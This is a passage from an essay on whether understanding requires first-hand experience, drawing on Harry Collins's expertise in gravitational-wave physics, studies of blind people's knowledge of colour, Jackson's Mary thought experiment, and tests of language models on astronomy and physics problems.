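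After many inquiries, Collins discovered that he was about ten years out of date. Physicists had once blamed the weather, but they later found that its effect was small and that the tiny ripples seismic waves cause in the ground were a much bigger problem. Escaping the ripples requires a much deeper tunnel. Collins had missed the change because he no longer spent enough time with the people who were discussing it.

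Physicists who leave a field fall behind too, but they can also find their mistakes by calculation. Given measurements of a gust of wind and a ripple in the ground, a physicist could have calculated the pull of each and might have noticed that the ripple mattered more, whereas Collins could only ask. He was also confident in his old answer, since it had once been right, and he looked into it only because the physicists disagreed with him.

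He could catch up on most technical matters in a short conversation, but learning whose opinion to trust takes years. In the first two days after GW150914 arrived, he saved 104 emails from 45 people. He knew about 20 of these people, and he estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. When he didn't know the writer, he often could not tell how seriously to take the email.

Collins and Evans suggest that a person's command of a specialist language fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. The wind mistake fits this well, although it is a single example.

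### What Collins could work out

Collins had the first two abilities on Hills's list, since he could follow the physicists' explanations and give his own. He could also work out the effect of a familiar cause, or the cause of a familiar effect, at least while his knowledge was current. Several of the 2015 questions went further by describing a changed case, such as one that asked how a laser ten times as powerful would affect an existing detector. At high frequencies, the main noise comes from the random arrival of particles of light. More light evens this out, making the detector more sensitive by a factor of √10, or about 3. At low frequencies, the light's uneven push on the mirrors can matter more, and a stronger beam makes that noise worse by the same factor. Someone who has listened to physicists for years can say which way each effect goes and why, without being able to derive the factor.

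But Collins may have heard the answers before, because the questions were about topics specialists often discuss. A written test can't show whether he worked something out or remembered it. His argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, then the director of LIGO, is better evidence that he could think for himself. Collins claimed that physicists needed to learn more about noise from a 40-metre prototype before they could trust the design of the 4-kilometre detectors. Barish answered that the prototype was already almost quiet enough, because arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

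Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which sends light back into the instrument to strengthen the beam. It had not, though the full-size detectors would need it. When Collins asked whether power recycling could add noise of its own, Barish agreed that it could, but said this would be a technical problem requiring hard work, not a fundamental one. Collins had found a real gap in the argument, even if Barish was right that it was not serious. He was drawing on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist.

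When Collins wrote up the exchange, he invited readers to guess his question about power recycling before they read it. He warned that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a subject when they do not. Ben could have followed everything Barish said and still not known what to ask.

Collins was weakest where the answer depended on a calculation. Another question in 2015 compared a detector that picks up signals from 5 hertz with a less sensitive one that starts at 1 hertz, and asked whether they would be equally good at measuring a pair of merging stars. By his own account, he was not so good on this topic. But the formula for the chirp mass contains the answer. For a given pair, the frequency climbs at a rate proportional to f^(11/3), so the time left before the merger is proportional to f^(−8/3). Starting at 1 hertz instead of 5 therefore makes the signal last

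5^(8/3) ≈ 73

times as long. For two neutron stars, that is more than five days instead of less than two hours. The longer signal gives a more precise chirp mass, and the Earth's motion over those days helps to show where in the sky the stars are. A physicist who had forgotten this could derive it again, whereas Collins would have to hear it from someone.

By Hills's standard, Collins understood a good deal about why gravitational-wave detectors work as they do, but he had only part of the ability to deal with changed cases. He also tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by talking to the people who worked on it, but he never understood it. Even with gravitational waves, he once tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. He later called the attempt futile.

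## Blind people's knowledge of colour: what first-hand experience adds

Harry Collins could not build a gravitational-wave detector, but he had as much experience of the waves themselves as any physicist, because nobody can feel them. Colour is different because most people can see it, while people born blind know about it only from others. In 1690 John Locke told the story of a blind man who studied hard to find out what colours were and then announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that no explanation could give such a person the idea of a colour. Psychologists have since found that blind people know far more about colour than his story suggests.

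### Sorting animals by name

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 means both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

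The researchers also measured how easy each feature is to put into words, using the labels that sighted people gave their piles. Their measure is the probability that two words picked at random from the labels for an animal are the same,

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of words and nᵢ is how often word i occurs. If 15 people say "grey" and five say "brown", D is (15 × 14 + 5 × 4)/(20 × 19) ≈ 0.61.

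| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How alike sighted people's words were (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about the colour of animals. Sighted people sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as white or grey, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern. If blind people learnt about animals by remembering what sighted people say, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people describe it briefly and in the same words.

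Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, but they were no more likely than sighted people to say that a bird has fur. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such reasoning can be more accurate than sight. Just over half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted participants said they have skin, since the scales are too fine to see easily. Colour is harder to infer, because polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white.

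Locke's writings suggest another explanation, which Kim and colleagues cannot fully rule out. Blind people have felt round things, so "round" means much the same to them as to sighted people, but "white" may be only a word that goes with "polar bear". This could make animals' colours hard to remember. It cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who had memorised the right words could put polar bears and swans in one pile without knowing how white looks. Many of the blind participants evidently did not know the animals' colours. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, suggest that they could not easily have learned them from the way sighted people talk.

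### Why two strawberries match and two books may not

In a further study in 2021, Kim, Bedny and others asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about reasons as well as facts. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the study's three experiments. In one, participants named a common colour for objects such as strawberries, stop signs and books. Nearly all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. The groups agreed much more closely on how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and were less sure about two books.

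People could have picked up these answers from talk about strawberries and stop signs, so the second experiment used invented objects. Participants imagined finding, for example, a green gem called an Enly on a remote island, where the islanders used it for power. They then judged how likely the next Enly was to be green. Blind and sighted participants answered almost identically. With real objects, blind participants had distinguished slightly less than sighted participants between natural things and things such as cars. That difference disappeared with the invented objects, so it probably came from what sighted people remembered rather than how they reasoned.

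In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention, and about a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) mentions a blind participant who thought that polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat. (A polar bear's skin is in fact black, though its fur looks white.)

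Many blind participants lacked facts that anyone could memorise, but they did well on changed cases. Ada, by contrast, remembered the mass limit for white dwarfs but not the reason for it. Marina Bedny, the study's senior author, says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* (2021) that "talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts".

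In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various manufactured objects have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's estimates. Both groups guessed more colours for objects that benefit from being colourful, but they often gave different reasons. One sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention". Sighted people could consult their memories, while blind people reached similar answers by thinking about what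 the objects are for.

### Which colours are alike

In 1978 Gloria Marmor, at Princeton, asked people to rank 36 pairs of colour words by similarity. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, people blind since infancy arranged the colours in nearly the same circle as sighted people, although they tended to swap gold with yellow and purple with violet. The blind participants said they had learnt this from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from talk about how to dress.

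Blind people even share some of the odder associations sighted people have with colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

However, people can know an object's colour without making use of it. The American Scholar also describes a 2007 study in which blind people knew the colours of fruit and vegetables but were less likely than sighted people to use them when picking the odd one out from, say, a banana, a pineapple and a lime. For these participants, the colour of a banana was a little like Ada's mass limit, a correct fact that did not affect how they thought about anything else. This need not be a failure of understanding, since colour matters less to someone who chooses fruit by touch and smell.

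Recent studies have looked for subtler differences. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) reanalysed one-minute descriptions of what words mean, given by 22 blind and 26 sighted Italian speakers. A computer turned each description into a series of points in a space of meanings, and the researchers measured how predictable the jumps between points were. Sighted people were less predictable on abstract words, especially emotions such as jealousy, than on concrete ones. Blind people showed no such gap and were unusually unpredictable on some highly visual words, such as "penguin". This would make sense if blind people learn about penguins mainly through talk, as everyone learns about democracy.

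The measure is questionable, though, because it counts a jump as large if it is at least as big as the median jump in the same description. About half the jumps in any description will therefore be large, however orderly the description is, and the score should depend almost entirely on how many jumps there are. The reported differences seem too big for such a measure, so they are hard to interpret. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025) provides simpler evidence. It reports that blind people mentioned fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people did, although the two groups shared a good deal of knowledge.

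### Colour knowledge in the brain

Brain scans suggest that blind and sighted people can give the same answers about colour using partly different brain areas. Yanchao Bi's group in Beijing looked for the areas that hold knowledge of what colour things are. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) reports that one area, near the front of the left temporal lobe, holds this knowledge in both blind and sighted people, while other areas hold it only in sighted people. The group concludes that the brain has at least two kinds of knowledge about objects, one derived from the senses and another from language and thought.

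Sighted people also seem to rely on colour knowledge that does not come from seeing. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from Bi's group, studied 33 stroke patients, most of whom had little damage to the visual areas involved. They showed the patients grey pictures of fruit and vegetables, asked whether each was normally red, and measured the nerve fibres that connect the visual areas to the area near the front of the temporal lobe. Patients with more damage to these fibres had weaker traces of colour knowledge in their visual areas and did worse on tests of what colour things are. All the patients could match the word "red" to a red patch, so they had not forgotten what it means.

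A correlation among 33 patients cannot prove that the damaged fibres were the cause, although it remained after the researchers controlled for total brain damage and damage to the early visual pathway. If they are right, even someone who has seen tomatoes all their life needs a link to the language system to know reliably that tomatoes are red.

### Answering as if sighted

Collins and Robert Evans also tested blind people's knowledge with the imitation game that Collins had played against a physicist. A sighted judge questions a sighted person and a blind person who answers as if sighted, and tries to tell them apart. In the reversed game, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person who answers as if blind. Collins reports that blind people do much better at passing as sighted than sighted people do at passing as blind.

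His explanation is that blind people spend their lives among people who talk about what they see, so they have many chances to acquire interactional expertise in the world of the sighted, while few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people talk about their lives. This seems right, and someone could test it by checking whether sighted people who grew up with blind parents are better than other sighted people at passing as blind, as it predicts. It also suggests that a little first-hand experience can be worth less than a lot of conversation, since anyone can close their eyes and experience not seeing for a few minutes.

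In a related experiment, judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, as Collins says in an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* This is weaker evidence, because most colour-blind people see some colours.

The result also depends on what the judge asks. A judge who knew the work of Kim and colleagues could ask for the colours of ten animals, and the answers would probably reveal many of the blind players. Even a blind player who got all ten right might not know what any of the colours looks like. Frank Jackson's thought experiment is about whether this matters.

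### Mary and the tomato

In 1982 Jackson, an Australian philosopher, imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows everything that physics and neuroscience can tell her about colour, including which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, how they affect the eye and what happens in the brain when someone says "that's red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

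1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. Therefore, some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He later rejected the argument, but philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong. Some deny that Mary learns anything. Daniel Dennett argued that if she knew everything physical, she would already know what to expect and would not be fooled if someone handed her a blue banana. This is hard to judge because nobody can easily imagine knowing that much. Most critics accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a new fact about the world.

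David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow say that when Mary, the colour scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, first sees red, she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it. On their view, knowing what red is like consists entirely of having these abilities. Earl Conee objected with the case of Martha, who has never seen cherry red but can picture any shade between two she has seen. Cherry red is one of these shades, so Martha is able to imagine it, but until she does so she doesn't seem to know what it is like.

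Conee thinks Mary gains acquaintance with red. A historian might know every fact about Bismarck without having met him. Meeting him would put the historian in a new relation to Bismarck, even if there was no new fact to learn. In the same way, Mary meets red for the first time. The difficulty is that Mary would naturally say "so this is what it's like", which sounds like a report of a discovery.

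On a third view, associated with Brian Loar, Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone who has studied a map of a town and then finds an arrow marked "you are here" can now think of one of the streets as "this one", but has not discovered a new street. Mary can likewise think of a brain process she already knew about as "this experience". Defenders of Jackson reply that the person with the map does learn something new, namely where they are, and that Mary's new way of thinking may depend on a feature of the experience that was missing from her books.

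Mary gains nothing on Hills's list under any of these replies. While still in the room, she could explain why tomatoes look red to most people and predict which colours someone would confuse if their eyes lacked one type of light-sensitive cell. After seeing the tomato, she still cannot say why the brain activity involved comes with this particular look, but neither can anyone else. She learns what red is like, but this does not help her explain it. But how colours look is part of the subject of colour, so her understanding did have a gap. Sliwa's complaint that Hills's list leaves out experience therefore has some force here.

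Mary knows that bananas are yellow, but she lacks first-hand experience of colour. Kim and colleagues found a different gap. A blind person who doesn't know that bananas are yellow can learn it from a single sentence, but will still lack the experience that Mary lacks. Mary is also closer to that experience than someone born blind because, as *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out, a person in a well-lit room sees black, white and grey with the cones, the same cells used for seeing colour.

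### Subjects without an experience of their own

Colour looks a certain way to people who see it, and how it looks is part of what they want to understand. Pain, music and the taste of coffee also have a characteristic experience that people want to understand. Prime numbers and the Earth's core do not, and nobody thinks a geophysicist has missed something about the core because she has never felt it.

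Black holes are like the Earth's core in that nobody has experienced either first-hand. Mary lacks an experience that almost everyone outside her room has, but nobody could tell astrophysicists what it is like to experience a black hole.

Everyone could still be missing the same thing. If all humans were blind, nobody would feel left out, but nobody would know how red looks. Ultraviolet light is a real example, since bees can see it and humans normally can't. Physicists nevertheless understand it as well as they understand visible light. They don't know how a flower looks to a bee, but that is a gap in their knowledge of bees. Similarly, if someone fell into Sagittarius A*, we might never know how the fall felt, but that would be a gap in our knowledge of the traveller rather than of the black hole.

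Anything the traveller learned about the interior would come from measurements, and a robot could take the same measurements without experiencing anything. Astrophysicists lack signals from the interior rather than experience of it.

### Sight, weight and motion

Astrophysicists have never experienced a black hole, but they have lifted heavy things, watched balls fall and seen lights go out. Perhaps they can understand black holes only because they can build the idea from such experiences. Russell's account of how we understand statements implies something similar.

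Some psychologists hold a modern version of this view, in which thinking about a thing reuses the brain's systems for perceiving and acting. Reading about colour or movement, for instance, activates the corresponding visual areas. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* sets out three possibilities: this activity may be necessary for knowledge, helpful but not necessary, or irrelevant. For colour, the research on blind people favours the second. They reason well about colours without ever having seen one, but sighted people know more about what colour things are.

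Sight is not necessary for physics. Kent Cullers, who was blind from birth, earned a doctorate in physics and worked on ways to detect faint signals in radio telescope data. But Cullers could feel weight and move about. Blind people also learn about shape by touch, which may be why their answers in the study by Kim and colleagues were closest to those of sighted people on shape. No study of blind people can show whether someone with no sensory experience could understand physics. The objection that human understanding of black holes depends on ordinary experience may therefore be right.

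However, such experience does not explain why some people understand black holes better than others. Ben has felt as much weight as Cleo, but it did not help him understand white dwarfs. Everyday experience can also mislead. Weight feels like a downward pull, but according to general relativity, what we feel is the ground pushing up. Einstein took a first step towards that theory in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. He needed to know what weight feels like to have this idea, but he did not need to fall himself.

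## Language models tested on physics they have read about

A blind physicist can still feel weight, but a language model has no body and learns about black holes mainly from what people have written. It is therefore a more extreme test of how much a learner can understand from words alone, and its answers are easy to mark. The results so far are uneven. In 2025 an OpenAI model outscored the best student in an international astronomy olympiad, but a slightly older model said that a cat that was already dead had a 50 per cent chance of being alive.

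### How a language model learns

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions. During training it receives text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training program then changes each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. A model can learn to complete "a black hole with twice the mass has a horizon twice as…" by picking up how horizons depend on mass, or because the sentence appeared in its training text, and the error is the same either way. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer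 and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models can also process images, write and run code, and search the web, so few still depend on text alone.

### Colour and space in models trained on text

Earlier models did learn from text alone, and researchers examined whether their internal numbers reflected the world that the text describes. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the numbers that such models use to represent colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two partly matched, much as Marmor's blind participants put colours in nearly the same circle as sighted people. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a model's internal numbers for its name. Both studies show that text contains more information about colour and space than one might expect, but not that a model uses this information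 when it answers a question.

Text also leaves things out. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' and people's ratings of several thousand words. The ratings agreed well on features such as how pleasant a thing is, less well on what it looks or smells like, and least on which parts of the body people use with it. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. These results resemble the finding that blind people know fewer facts about the colours of animals than sighted people do, though the blind participants reasoned well about colour.

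A gap in reasoning would matter more for Hills's list. Also in 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. The researchers call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Examiners usually assume that a student who can define a term can also use it, because people's misunderstandings tend to show up in their definitions. If a model's misunderstandings don't show up in its definitions, then a good explanation (the second ability on the list) is weaker evidence that the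 model has the other abilities than it would be for a student.

### An astronomy olympiad

Exam problems that require long calculations are harder to solve by repeating definitions. In *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five models 49 theory and 8 data-analysis problems set at the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics between 2022 and 2025. Each model had one attempt at each problem and the same sheet of constants and formulas as the students. Two people with long experience of the olympiad marked the answers by the official rules. The study left out the observing round, which requires observing the sky with a telescope.

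| Model | Theory (%) | Theory: geometry (%) | Theory: other physics (%) | Data analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6 | 78.6 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 76.1 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.5 | 64.2 | 89.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7 | 52.8 | 77.1 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 70.3 | 47.9 |

A gold medal requires a lower score than one might expect, because the threshold is 160 per cent of the median and the median in theory was only 19.6 per cent in 2025. The rankings are more impressive, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 came first or second in every theory exam, against 200 to 300 of the world's best school students each year.

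The models might have seen the older problems and their solutions during training. But the 2025 olympiad took place in August, after the latest date covered by any of the models' training data, so they could not have memorised its answers. GPT-5 scored 86.8 per cent on that theory exam, slightly above its average. Solving the problems requires working out what follows in new situations, so they test the fourth ability on Hills's list, concluding that p′ from q′. On this evidence, the better models had a good deal of this ability.

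But their mistakes were odd. GPT-5 wrote equations for triangles on a sphere that broke basic rules of geometry. Pinheiro and colleagues suggest that the models were at a disadvantage in geometry because they could not sketch while they reasoned. All the models mixed up the kinds of year that astronomers use, and some got distances wrong by a factor of ten or more. GPT-5 also did better on the problems that students found hard than on those they found easy. There were only ten easy problems, so a couple of slips could explain this, but what is difficult for a person may not be difficult for a model.

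### Symmetries around a spinning black hole

Whoever writes an exam problem knows that it can be solved in an hour or so. Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University who later joined OpenAI, tested a model on a harder problem. In June 2025 he published new symmetries of an equation that describes black holes. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he could count on his hands the people who could have found them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro that August, he asked it to find the equation's symmetries.

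The equation describes a simple kind of field, ψ, that surrounds a spinning black hole and doesn't change with time:

∂/∂r (Δ ∂ψ/∂r) + ∂/∂x ((1 − x²) ∂ψ/∂x) = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

Here r is the distance from the centre, x is the cosine of the angle from the spin axis, M is the mass, and a measures the spin, in units where G and c are 1. A symmetry is a rule that turns any solution into another solution. The symmetries matter to physicists because they help explain why, in general relativity, a companion's steady pull raises no tidal bulge on a black hole.

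In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Lupsasca reports that GPT-5 Pro worked on the question for five minutes and wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial symmetries. He started a new conversation and first asked about the same equation in empty space, with M and a both zero. After ten minutes the model gave the right answer, including a set of three related symmetries. He then repeated the original question, and after eighteen minutes the model produced the three symmetries for a spinning black hole, which agreed with his paper. According to Lupsasca, the model had no access to that paper.

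He gave no other help, but the warm-up was a bigger hint than it looks. Define two new coordinates,

ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x.

In terms of ρ and z, the black hole equation becomes exactly the equation for empty space. The easy and hard problems are therefore the same problem in different coordinates, and anyone who notices this can convert the three symmetries from one to the other with routine algebra. Nobody told GPT-5 Pro about the connection, so it either found it or did the long calculation. But Lupsasca chose such a good warm-up, and knew to try again after the first answer, because he already knew the right one, and a physicist who didn't would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

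This is a single conversation, and Bubeck and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can change the result. The conversation suggests that the model could apply an explanation to a difficult new case, as Hills requires, but not that it could do so reliably or detect when it had failed.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Good predictions don't require a grasp of causes. Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses and used this to predict their positions, but Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits resembles Kepler or Newton. The network was the same type as a language model, though with only 109 million adjustable numbers. It learnt from ten million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions, and its training included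 no text about physics.

It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using some true values as examples. If it had learned anything like Newton's law, it should have needed few examples, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these forces, they found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the force did not depend on distance. A simple program that could look up the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples every time.

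Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models that had certainly read about gravity: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and an unexplained "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The outcome was the strength of the force. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the square of the distance gives

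(26.06² + 7.01²) × 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0212.

Under Newton's law, the answer for each position in that solar system is 0.0212 divided by the square of the distance, so someone who thought of gravity could fill in the whole list. Most of the models' answers were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but the prompt did not mention force, and they failed to recognise that the law applied. Ben has the same difficulty with white dwarfs. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

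Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the small network's failure had a more specific cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did this badly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

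With 100 past positions, a network's internal numbers encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost exactly, and the force less well. With only the last two, it was the other way round. Newton's law explains why two are enough. If Δt is the time between positions, the next one is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − (GM r_now/|r_now|³) Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the Sun's pull. A network that is not given the rest of the orbit cannot extend the ellipse, so it has to calculate the pull.

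The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions because it could average out noise over many positions, so it would have ranked higher on a test of prediction alone. But if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, this network would presumably keep predicting the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the Newton-like network to cope better with such changes, though they did not test this. They also had to know to look for a force before they could find one inside the network. They did show that a network of this type can learn Newton's law from positions, and that whether it does depends on fairly simple choices about its training.

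### A merger that LIGO should not have seen

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested models with a deliberately misleading prompt. They told the models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and that astronomers were looking for the expected burst of light. They then asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal. Harry Collins wrote the prompt himself, though he cannot do the calculations.

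No neutron star can have 10 solar masses, because the limit is about 2.5. Only one or two of the models noticed. None noticed the problem with the black hole. A small body can't orbit stably closer than three Schwarzschild radii from a black hole that does not spin, and at that distance its waves have a frequency of

f = c³/(6√6 πGM) ≈ 4 hertz

for 1,000 Suns. LIGO can hardly detect anything below about 10 hertz because the ground shakes too much, and its searches use no templates for such a system. A rapid spin could raise the frequency several times, to near the bottom of LIGO's range, so Collins and colleagues may go slightly too far when they say that LIGO could not possibly detect it. But a specialist would certainly have asked. There is a third problem too. The stretching near so heavy a black hole is too weak to tear a neutron star apart, so the black hole would swallow it whole. Nobody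 should expect a burst of light.

Each of these objections takes only a line or two of physics, which the better models could probably have produced if asked. But the prompt told them to write a paper, and a model that has learnt to do what users ask may not question what they say. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models did not check the claim than that they could not. Failing to check is still a serious weakness in anyone who is supposed to understand a subject, and it resembles GPT-5 Pro's failure to doubt its first answer about the symmetries.

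Another question was whether LIGO could detect a "breathing" wave, which stretches and squeezes space equally in all directions perpendicular to its path. Such a wave coming from directly overhead would change the length of both arms by the same amount and produce no signal. A wave travelling along one arm would change the length of only the other, and LIGO could detect it. Most models gave a bland description of how the detectors work. Some made suggestions that overlooked practical limits. For example, nobody can turn a detector with 4-kilometre arms or predict when a wave will arrive and from where.

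Models did much better on questions that textbooks answer. Two physicists gave GPT-5.1 between 7 and 9 out of 10 when it explained whether gravitational waves exist, what they are and whether anyone can detect them. Collins and colleagues then gave the same model ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work that mainstream physicists reject, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Its marks on these questions fell to 2 or less. The drop shows how much the model's answers depend on someone else having separated good physics from bad. It doesn't show that the model couldn't do this itself, because it was following instructions.

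### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Physicists decide quickly whether to take a paper seriously, mostly without reading it. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a 2014 study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor. The professor argued that detectors like LIGO, whose laser beams travel through a vacuum, could not detect gravitational waves. One physicist admired the paper's professional style, remarking, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of them planned to study it further.

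They told Collins that they had never heard of the article, its author or the journal. The author had achieved little in science before, and the journal's writers mostly cited one another. Something about the style seemed wrong. The article also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause that physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously. Collins added that training steers physicists toward some journals and away from others without anyone saying so.

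Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn these things by talking to one another in small groups, and that language models have no access to those conversations. On their account, a model does well on questions that people have argued out and written down the answers to, but badly on those still being argued about in corridors and over lunch.

Some of the reasons are easier to find in writing than this suggests. A model with a search engine can check whether anyone cites an author or whether a journal's contributors cite mainly each other. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar judgements this way, but object that such statistics would also exclude every new idea, since a new idea has no citations. Physicists make exceptions for people who have earned them. When Joseph Weber claimed that his bars were far more sensitive than anyone had thought, they considered the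 claim because of who he was.

Physicists ignored his 1996 paper, which claimed that the bars had responded at the same time as bursts of gamma rays from space. Anyone who relied on the literature at the time would have found an article in a regular journal, by the founder of the field, and nothing in print against it. Their rejection therefore left almost no text for a model to learn from. Today a model can read that they ignored the paper, but only because Collins asked them about it and published what they said.

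Collins doubts that even he could make these judgements as physicists do, since he never had a general training in physics. Collins and Thorne think that a model could in principle join a group of specialists and learn from their talk, as Collins did, but that it too would lack that training.

### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne claim more broadly that models seem to get cleverer only because people write more. Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, which hold a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The first choice is right one time in three, so swapping wins the car two times in three. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the boxes had glass doors, which would let the contestant see the car, but it still recommended swapping. About a year later it answered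 correctly. Collins and Thorne suggest that people had discussed the glass doors online by then.

In April 2025 they tried a new version, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models recommended swapping. Ten people gave usable answers, and all ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. In that case the contestant should keep the first box, which holds a goat two times in three.

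The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers had first explained the standard problem and its solution to the people, which would lead most of them to look for what was different about the new one. The models had no such cue. The question also leaves out what the contestant wants, and two of the people wrongly put the odds at fifty-fifty. But 20 out of 20 is striking, and the same thing happens with other famous puzzles. When Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's cat in which the cat was already dead when it went into the box, the model put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50 per cent. In such cases the models have the standard explanation but miss the change that makes it irrelevant. This is a failure of the abilities on Hills's list that involve a changed case.

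Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, because people will write about it. This makes their claim hard to test with puzzles, since they can attribute any later success to the published discussion. A better test is a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

### Results that no text contained

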